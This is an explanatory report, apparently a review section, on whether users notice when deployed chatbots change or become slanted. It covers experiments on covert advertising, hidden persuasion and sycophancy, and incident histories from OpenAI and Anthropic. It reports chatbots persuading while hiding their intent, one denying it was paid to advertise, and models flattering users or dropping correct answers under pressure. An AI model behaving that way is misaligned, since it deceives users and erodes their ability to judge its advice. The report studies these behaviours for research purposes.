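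A replacement during a conversation may be even harder to notice, because the new model receives the old one's answers as part of its input. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) switched models before the last turn of conversations about a text. The new model sometimes relied on the old model's answers instead of the text. Scores rose or fell by at most about 0.04, depending on which model came first.

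A new model can also pick up the old one's habits. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) gave a larger model the history of a much smaller one from the same family, in multi-session tasks. Some features of the larger model's reasoning, including how much it verified, fell almost to the smaller model's level. Neither study involved human users, but both suggest that a swap may be hardest to notice just after it happens, while the new model is still following the old one's example. The differences may become clear only when the user starts a new conversation, and the user may then attribute them to the new topic.

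## Do people notice when a chatbot's advice becomes slanted, flattering or commercial?

A chatbot can begin to favour a sponsor's products, a political party or the user's own opinions while still writing fluently and making few extra errors. Many questions, such as which running shoe to buy or how a city should divide its budget, have no single right answer, so people can't detect the change by seeing how the advice turns out.

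Most experiments on slanted, flattering or commercial chatbot advice test whether people notice the slant within one session, usually with a chatbot they have never used before. Few test whether people notice that a chatbot is behaving differently from before. Someone can notice a slant without noticing a change, as when a newcomer recognises an advertisement but doesn't know whether the chatbot has always carried it. A regular user may also see that a chatbot has started to mention a certain brand without realising that the mention is an advertisement.

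### Advertisements inside the answer

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked suitable products into its replies. They told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants completed three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, and one of their own choosing, then chatted freely for three minutes. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw the same kind of advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. About half of each group used GPT-4o, and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

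The chatbot promoted products about eight times per conversation. In the groups that received advertisements, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw the names of two course providers and assumed the chatbot had chosen them because they were popular. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only four people clicked on it.

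People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o, the better model, gave it higher average ratings for credibility and helpfulness than people whose GPT-4o had no advertisements, and some mistook the product links for references. They also said more often than other participants that the chatbot had changed their minds. Labelling the advertisements lowered both trust and willingness to follow suggestions. However, each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 people, and the evidence about influence comes from what participants wrote, not from what they bought.

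People would have had difficulty noticing the change from the accuracy of the answers. In a separate test with a smaller model, the advertising instructions lowered its score on a set of exam questions from 64.6% to 62.2%. Even a perfect observer, allowed one false alarm per 1,000 questions, would need about 430 questions to detect that drop.

Some participants recognised the advertising because they knew how other chatbots behaved. One called it "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". Nearly all participants had used ChatGPT, and Tang and colleagues think the contrast with it helped many of those who detected the advertisements. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether people notice a change from earlier behaviour, and it suggests that experience helps. The contrast will fade if advertising becomes normal. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*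 (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, though the company said they would not alter the chatbot's replies.

Asking the chatbot about the advertising was not a reliable check either. About 18 participants did so, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

### Steering without obvious advertising

In a larger experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue. A computer had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, then said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted.

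The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
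| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people, only 22.3% of them reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when it also hid its intent. Those who suspected something were usually right about which books it favoured, with average accuracies of 80% and 68% respectively, so most people failed because they never became suspicious.

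Even these percentages overstate people's ability to detect persuasion, because some people report bias in any system. The published scores imply that about 10% reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. If that is the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. These values are rough and probably a little low, because the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first, and some of the 10% may have noticed that.

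The persuasion was hard to see partly because of what the chatbot left out. Conversations were more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model gave other books flat descriptions or added caveats to them. A shopper who reads a dull description has no way of knowing that the same model could have written an enthusiastic one. (The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation and may not be the cause.)

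Unlike these shoppers, a regular user would have seen how the chatbot described books before it had sponsors. Salvi and colleagues studied only a single session, so they could not test whether that helps people notice the change.

### Advice built around the user

People may realise that advice has influenced them without thinking less of the adviser. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, measured the two separately. They asked 240 people with experience of investing to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Real market data supported several reasonable rankings. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible orders in advance, and it argued for that order as if it were its own judgement.

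For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values, but kept the facts about the companies the same. Separately, it matched its tone to the personality of half the participants. This had no reliable effect on their decisions.

| | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
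| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Rated the quality of its responses (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Trusted its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Participants saw clearly that the AI had tailored its advice, but they recognised its influence only roughly. In a random pair of participants, one whose AI used personal details and one whose AI did not, the first would report feeling more influenced about 61% of the time.

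That figure may partly reflect people's memory of their own behaviour. Participants rated the AI's influence just after ranking the shares for the second time, so those who had changed their ranking had an obvious reason to say the AI had affected it. Because they gave this rating after the second ranking, the result can't show whether recognising the influence earlier would have protected them. Rahman and colleagues question whether awareness alone is enough.

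People who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, although they were less inclined to think it was right. They moved further partly because they started further from it, but that doesn't explain their greater doubt about whether the AI was right.

No participant saw the AI change from general to personalised advice. But a provider that made this change to a chatbot already in use and tracked only user ratings could miss a large effect on decisions. Such a change is realistic, since OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature in June 2026 that uses people's financial accounts and saved "financial memories" to personalise its answers.

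### Political slant and hidden aims

Research on slanted assistants began with writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

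Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether people recognise such a slant. They had 299 Americans discuss unfamiliar political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants tended to shift their opinions and budgets in the direction of the slant, even when it went against their own party. For example, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

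When asked at the end whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of people with a slanted version said it probably or definitely was. This is higher than the detection rates for covert selling, but the analysis leaves out how many people with the neutral version gave the same answer. d′ would be about 0.9 if 20% of them did, but zero if 54% did.

People who recognised the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Participants also judged the chatbot's slant after both tasks, so some may have recognised it only after it had influenced them.

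People may resist a slant better when they know about it in advance. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports a 2026 experiment that warned some people before they talked to a chatbot. In one version, the warning said that the chatbot leaned towards the party they opposed. The experiment found that chatbots were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. Such a warning gives people a reason to resist from the first message, but it does not test whether they could have noticed the slant themselves.

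People are much less likely to mention a hidden aim when nobody asks about one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial or emotional problems with a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative ones. In the financial tasks, 13% of people with one manipulative assistant and 29% with the other mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while nobody with the neutral assistant did. In the emotional tasks, 8% and 10% did, compared with 2.5% for the neutral assistant, but chance could easily explain that difference. At least three-quarters of the people with each manipulative assistant still called it helpful.

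The rates of unprompted suspicion are probably a better guide to everyday use than Fisher's 54%, because outside an experiment nobody asks users whether the chatbot was biased. However, the two studies used different assistants and tasks.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them. It can greatly reduce accuracy, but mainly when the user is wrong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions instructed to be objective or strongly sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, the objective version 55% and the sycophantic version 90%. When tested on factual questions under conversational pressure to change its answers, the ordinary chatbot was 60% accurate, the objective version 82% and the sycophantic version 9%.

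Flattery also undermines a check users might rely on, which is comparing the AI's answers with their own. In the earlier example, a user who is right 75% of the time agrees with a 90% reliable AI in 70% of cases. Suppose the AI starts switching to the user's answer in half of their disagreements. Agreement rises to 85%, but the AI's reliability falls to 82.5% because it abandons more correct answers than wrong ones. A user who judges the AI by how often it agrees with them would conclude that it has improved.

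People do not readily describe a flattering adviser as biased. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants called a sycophantic AI objective or unbiased in 7% of their written comments about it, and a non-sycophantic AI in 8%.

One small study comes closer to testing whether people notice a change, because each participant used two versions. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, without being told to expect a difference. Half said they noticed none, though with so few people the true share could be from about 30% to 70%. Nobody used the same chatbot twice, so we don't know how many would have reported a difference between identical chatbots. Those who did notice a difference described traits related to sycophancy, but not how these had affected their work.

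There is also good evidence that people can recognise strong flattery when prompted to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people completed a questionnaire on behaviours such as uncritical agreement, and rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones. With a gap that large, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. However, people knew from the questions what to look for, and the two kinds of chatbot differed greatly in how sycophantic they were.

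Users who notice flattery may not object to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to cite useful advice as the reason for their choice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said they chose it because it was the most objective. A provider that relied on complaints to detect flattery would therefore miss users who noticed it and liked it.

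### Drift within one conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can also shift during a long conversation, as earlier messages affect later replies. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested how well people judge such a chatbot and whether displaying its internal state helps. They told 246 participants to pay attention to how its personality changed.

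The display showed six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. To measure a trait, the researchers had the model answer questions while showing the trait and while showing its opposite. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, that represents the trait. If a is the model's activations at the end of the user's latest message, then

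trait score = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

The score measures how far the model's state lies along that direction just before it replies. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 at one extreme of a trait to 1 at the other.

Participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its traits, then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Each participant's error was the square root of the average squared difference between their ratings and the model's internal scores. In the first session, when nobody had a display, the average error rose after the chat, from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing chatbot. An error of 0.71 is about a third of the whole scale.

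In the second session, one group again had no display, another saw a fixed chart of the scores at the start, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message. After each message, the updating version also opened a graph showing the history of the trait whose score had changed most since the previous message, and printed a line such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" in the chat. It put pulsing outlines around the message, the latest point on the graph and the trait on the main chart.

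Both displays helped modestly. A randomly chosen person with a display had a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, and the updating display beat the fixed one by a similar margin. The updating display's advantage over the fixed one appeared when the researchers compared people's ratings with the model's average score over the conversation. It had no significant advantage in helping people judge the model's final state, which matters more to someone who wants to know what the chatbot has become. Karny and colleagues expected this because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation.

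The study tested the charts and cues only together, so it does not show whether the cues themselves helped. The cues can also miss gradual drift, because a trait that moves slightly in the same direction with every message may never be the one that has moved most since the last message.

A larger problem is that the researchers graded people against the same internal scores that the displays showed, so people could reduce their error by remembering the chart, without noticing anything new in the replies. The scores may also differ from the behaviour a reader would see. One participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies were kind, but its average empathy score was −0.38. The replies did read as supportive, so the participant may have been right.

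Another participant did notice a mismatch. The fixed chart showed slight empathy, but the score fell sharply after the conversation turned to personal finance and stayed low. The participant found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it accordingly. This single case suggests that users can sometimes detect a shift from the text alone.

Only people without a display became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, although their ratings were no better.

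### When the user's standard moves too

To notice that a chatbot's advice has changed, people have to compare it with their sense of what is normal. That sense comes partly from the chatbot itself, so it can shift as the advice changes.

Suppose flattery runs from 0 to 100, and after each conversation a user's idea of normal moves a fifth of the way towards the latest level. This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. If flattery jumps by 30 points overnight, the next conversation is 30 points above normal. The following ones are 24, 19, 15, 12 and 10 points above it. If flattery instead rises by one point per conversation, the gap approaches a limit of

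gap = rise per conversation / learning rate = 1 / 0.2 = 5 points.

After 30 conversations the total rise is the same, but with the gradual change the chatbot has never seemed even 5 points more flattering than normal to the user. Someone who notices only gaps of more than 10 points would have five chances to detect the sudden change and none to detect the gradual one. A user with a fixed standard, such as a set of saved answers, would see the full 30-point rise in both cases.

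Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that repeated use also changes what people accept as evidence, how confident they must be before acting and how often they verify an answer. A chatbot that supports a user's views could gradually lead that user to check less, making them less likely to notice that its advice had become slanted.

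They propose this as a framework for research and do not test it, but parts of it have support. Jakesch's participants changed their opinions after one writing task, so an assistant can change the views people use to judge its next suggestion. To show that a moving standard hides gradual change, a study would have to follow people for weeks, give some a chatbot that drifts and others one that stays the same, and ask both groups whether their chatbot has changed.

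If the argument is right, users should notice abrupt changes most easily, which fits the public reaction when ChatGPT suddenly became more flattering in April 2025. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' own discussions of flattery in ChatGPT. In about 9% of them, people raised serious concerns, for example that the flattery encouraged poor decisions. Some felt that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would support any position, while others valued the reassurance. These discussions show that some users notice flattery without a researcher's prompting, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because people who noticed nothing had no reason to take part.

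## Who noticed when deployed chatbots changed without notice?

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT suddenly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it after only a few days. Other quiet changes have lasted for weeks while users and developers disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Developers' accounts are the best evidence on these cases, because only the developer knows what changed and when. But companies usually publish them after public complaints, so changes that nobody noticed are mostly missing from the record.

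### The flattering update

OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not announce the update because it expected the difference to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version's behaviour had generally produced good results. The company had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the group seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said that this one felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI released the version because it gave the favourable test results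 more weight than the unease of a few staff.

After two days of watching usage data and user feedback, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users had complained about the model's tone and that OpenAI admitted it had relied too heavily on their short-term feedback.

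The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. When training the new version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more flattering. The A/B test then measured the new version partly by the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, even if its advice has become worse.

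The testers noticed that something had changed but did not work out what. OpenAI has since decided to give such impressions more weight, and to let them block a release even when the figures look good. That may be wise, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often testers raise false alarms. They may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published how often that happened.

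### Faults in some answers but not others

The faults in Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 were much harder to recognise than flattery because they spoiled only some of the answers, whereas a flattering model flatters nearly everyone who uses it.

The most widespread fault was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

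Two more bugs appeared around 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it received "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Users had good reason to disagree, because misrouting affected only some of them. If 30% of Claude Code users had a misrouted message, then in 42% of random pairs of users, exactly one had been affected.

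The severity also varied greatly from person to person. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. Suppose that 5% of normal answers are bad and that misrouting raises the share to 50%. The table uses Siegmund's approximation to estimate how many requests a perfect observer would need to detect the change, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 requests.

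| Share of a user's requests misrouted | Share of bad answers | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.4% | About 700 |
| 16% | 12.2% | About 65 |
| 100% | 50% | About 6 |

A user whose whole conversation went to the wrong server could have recognised the fault within minutes. A user who had only the average share of requests misrouted in mid-August had almost no chance of recognising it, because after 700 requests a false alarm would be nearly as likely as a real detection.

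Anthropic's own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to the company's account, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a test task. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers.

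Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the routing error became more common, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The error had affected fewer than 1% of requests for more than three weeks before then, without causing a comparable rise. This fits the idea that the public reacts to a fault once it is common enough, though two newer bugs had also been active for several days and may have caused some of the complaints.

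Users had to wait for Anthropic to confirm that Claude had got worse. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, listed two bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Many users had suspected that Anthropic was secretly running a cheaper version of the model at busy times. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. If that is true, these users had noticed a real decline but misidentified its cause.

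### Three separate changes to Claude Code

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic later identified three changes, including the instruction to write shorter answers and the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, both discussed above. The company had announced the earliest change. On 4 March, it lowered the default effort Claude Code puts into a task from high to medium because the high setting sometimes made the program appear frozen, and a message inside the program explained the decision.

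Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence at medium effort, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added notices and a more visible control for changing the setting, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on 7 April, 34 days after lowering it.

It is hard to know how many of these users had noticed the difference on their own. The message may have made some of them suspicious, leading them to blame ordinary mistakes on the new setting. Others presumably closed the message without reading it, so they were unaware of the announcement when the change reached them.

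The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic employees' everyday use of the product. It affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only on the company's internal systems, also made the bug difficult to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by submitting feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

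Public complaints can lag behind the faults that cause them. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. By then Anthropic had restored the higher effort setting and released a fix for the reasoning bug, but had not yet added the instruction to write shorter answers. Someone who dated the fault by the news coverage would have looked in the one week when none of the three changes was active for users with the latest version.

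The delay also affected users' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. After the company explained the faults and announced that it had fixed them all, one user wrote that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days. Anthropic may have missed a fault, or this user may have noticed ordinary errors more readily after weeks of trouble.

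### A habit that took months to explain

Some changes are easy to recognise but do so little harm that nobody hurries to investigate. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

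A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common. If "goblin" had previously appeared in one answer in 1,000, it would now appear in fewer than three in 1,000, a change that an individual user could hardly notice. OpenAI could measure the rise easily because it had a huge number of answers, but only after somebody had suggested which word to count.

The numbers did not alarm OpenAI at first. After GPT-5.4 was released the following March, staff and users noticed a larger increase. OpenAI then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, making the word about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had unintentionally given higher rewards for metaphors about such creatures when training that personality, and the habit had spread to responses without it.

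Mentions of these creatures increased gradually over several models, and people still noticed. This is some evidence against the fear that users get used to any change that comes slowly enough. But the word "goblin" is more out of place in an answer about software than slightly too much praise would be. The table compares this case with the others.

| Change | Did the developer announce it? | What users noticed | Time until the developer acted | Developer's own tests |
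|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | No | Flattery and an odd tone | 3–4 days | Mostly favourable, but some testers uneasy |
| Misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | No | Inconsistent, worse answers | 30 days | Missed the fault |
| Stray characters from Claude, 2025 | No | Thai or Chinese text in English answers | 8 days | Anthropic added a test for it afterwards |
| Lower effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Answers seemed less intelligent | 34 days | Slight loss of intelligence |
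| Discarded reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | No | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days | Missed the fault |
| Goblins in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | No | Strange metaphors | About four months | A word count found the increase after complaints |

These times include confirming a complaint, finding its cause and deciding whether to act, so they do not measure how quickly users noticed. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o without first understanding exactly what had gone wrong with the new one, whereas Anthropic had to disentangle several faults. Even so, the two quickest repairs in the table followed symptoms that an ordinary user could describe precisely.

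### Losing a familiar model, and suspecting a hidden one

Long-term users of a chatbot with a distinct personality remember its usual behavior well, so they can compare new responses with it. In February 2023 Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, removed erotic role play without warning users. Companions that had taken part for months began to refuse or change the subject. Users noticed at once, and some described the change as the loss of a partner. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. This is one of the clearest examples of users detecting a quiet change, but the cue was also unusually obvious because the app was refusing what it had done the day before.

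Automatic routing provides much less certain evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router that chose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users had complained about poor answers, but they could not see which model had written them, so they could not have told a broken router from a disappointing new model.

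OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. These users knew that a new model had arrived, so their reaction shows how much they valued the old one, not whether they could have detected an unannounced replacement. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back and to show which model was answering.

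Users can still suspect a change when a chatbot displays the model's name. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, posted on OpenAI's user forum, a customer who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol reports that answers to complex requests suddenly became extremely fast around 1 September 2026. They often seemed to skip the deeper reasoning the customer was used to. Another forum post, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, concludes from the speed, the quality and a label in the system's response that a smaller model was answering instead.

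Both users compared the chatbot with their own experience of it. The label is better evidence than a general feeling that the model has got worse, but neither post proves that the model was swapped. Fast, shallow answers can also come from the right model with the wrong settings, as in January 2026, when OpenAI accidentally shortened the working time of its "Extended" option. A user who reported a secret model swap that month would have noticed a real change but misidentified its cause.

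### Complaints with no known change

In August 2024, users complained that Claude had become less helpful. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread problems and that it had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the system that runs it. If this was accurate, the complaints were a false alarm.

A developer's failure to find a fault is, by itself, weak evidence that none exists, because Anthropic's tests missed real faults in 2025 and 2026. A developer's statement that it changed nothing is stronger evidence, since a company should know what it has altered. But that statement would not rule out a problem that began without a deliberate change to the model or system, such as failing hardware.

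OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints in October 2025 that its programming assistant, Codex, had become worse. The complaints had increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September. Neither the staff's own use of Codex nor the company's main product figures showed a decline. OpenAI nevertheless assigned a group of engineers to the problem full-time for a week, moved its employees to the same setup as customers and made it possible to trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer.

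Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline, but did find smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team also found that people were using Codex differently. When a conversation nearly reaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, and tests confirmed that performance falls as summaries accumulate. Users were also connecting Codex to more external tools, but in the team's tests it did better with simpler setups.

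Suppose a programmer uses the same assistant on a project that starts small in September and becomes large and complicated by October. The assistant will make more mistakes even if it would perform exactly as before on the original task. This resembles dataset shift, except that the user caused it. The programmer is right that the advice has got worse, but the assistant's developer will find nothing wrong when rerunning the September tests.

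The team also found a less obvious explanation for complaints about speed. Response times had improved, but the model sometimes retried a failed task repeatedly, waiting longer each time, which would make the assistant seem slower to users.

The investigation missed a fault in a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025, which silently removed settings that some programs need to find fast software libraries. The programs usually still ran, but much more slowly. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes a test in which a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The user traced the cause and reported it in January 2026 with a way to reproduce it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

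Some of the users whose complaints seemed unexplained in October may therefore have been right. But the fault affected only people with certain technical setups, and it cannot explain the complaints that began in September, before the faulty version existed. A wave of complaints can include both correct reports of several small faults and false alarms, in which case a single verdict on all of them will be wrong about some.

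Heavy use can produce false alarms too. When users said in 2023 that GPT-4 had become less capable, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, suggested that they were noticing problems they had missed before because they were using it more. This is plausible, since a new user of a 90% reliable system might see no errors on the first day and dozens over the next month. But OpenAI had an interest in explaining the complaints this way, and researchers soon found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed.

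### A different answer or a lost ability?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who reported the fall in directly runnable code mentioned earlier, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The most striking result in the first version of their paper was that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

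In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. After trying composite numbers, they concluded that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number. The test had made a change in the model's default answer look like an almost total loss of ability.

The objection can be stated in terms of signal detection theory, where answering "prime" is a hit if the number is prime and a false alarm if it is composite. If the March version said "prime" for 97.6% of both primes and composites, and the June version for 2.4% of both, then sensitivity (d′) was zero in both months and only response bias (c) changed, from −1.98 to 1.98. A test containing only primes measures hits but not false alarms, so it cannot distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change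 in bias.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their 500 primes. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the March version must have been doing more than repeating one answer. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. The objection therefore invalidates the original figures, but some evidence of a real decline remains.

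The distinction can matter less to users than to researchers. Someone who relied on the model to recognise primes would have received different answers in June, whether or not it had lost any ability. But such a user could easily draw the wrong conclusion, thinking that GPT-4 had collapsed if they happened to ask mostly about primes, or that it had improved if they asked mostly about composites.

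### How much complaints can reveal

Many users together can detect a change that none of them could detect alone, but some users will also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot 20 questions a week and learn which answers were wrong. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, they get two wrong answers a week on average, but about 11,000 of them get six or more by chance. If 1% of those 11,000 complain publicly, there will be about 110 complaints a week about a chatbot that has not changed.

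If reliability falls to 80%, about 196,000 people will get six or more wrong answers in a week. At the same complaint rate, they will make about 1,960 complaints in the first week, 17 times the usual number. A perfect observer who saw only one person's questions would need about three weeks to detect the fall.

The calculation holds only if users remain equally willing to complain. If a news story led 5% of users with a bad week to post about it, instead of 1%, complaints would rise to about 560 without any change in the chatbot. The complaints would describe real errors, so reading them carefully would not reveal the false alarm. Complaints from different people are also less independent than they look, because a user who has read that the model is getting worse may see the next mistake as evidence of it.

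Developers have far more data, which could reveal faults that affect even a tiny share of requests. In the earlier example with misrouted requests, where 5% of normal answers are bad, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would raise the number of bad answers per million from 50,000 to 53,600. Chance alone would typically change that number by only about 220. But the developer would have to know which answers were bad and rule out changes in what people were asking as the cause. Anthropic had enough requests in August 2025 but lacked a sensitive enough measure of answer quality.

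Public complaints are almost no use for estimating the hit rate, the share of affected people who noticed. Nobody surveyed the 30% of Claude Code users who had a misrouted message. Some complained, but the others may have noticed and said nothing, blamed themselves, or accepted a bad answer as a good one. Counting posts cannot separate these groups, and it leaves out everyone who stopped using the product without explaining why.

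Most of these cases also involve people who were well placed to notice. Programmers can often run the code they receive and see it fail, and many know how to write a useful fault report. Replika's users had talked to the same companion for months. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash may never find out whether the answer was right, so a similar fault in legal or medical advice could last much longer before anyone complained publicly.

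## Do clinicians notice when a hospital AI tool drifts or is updated?

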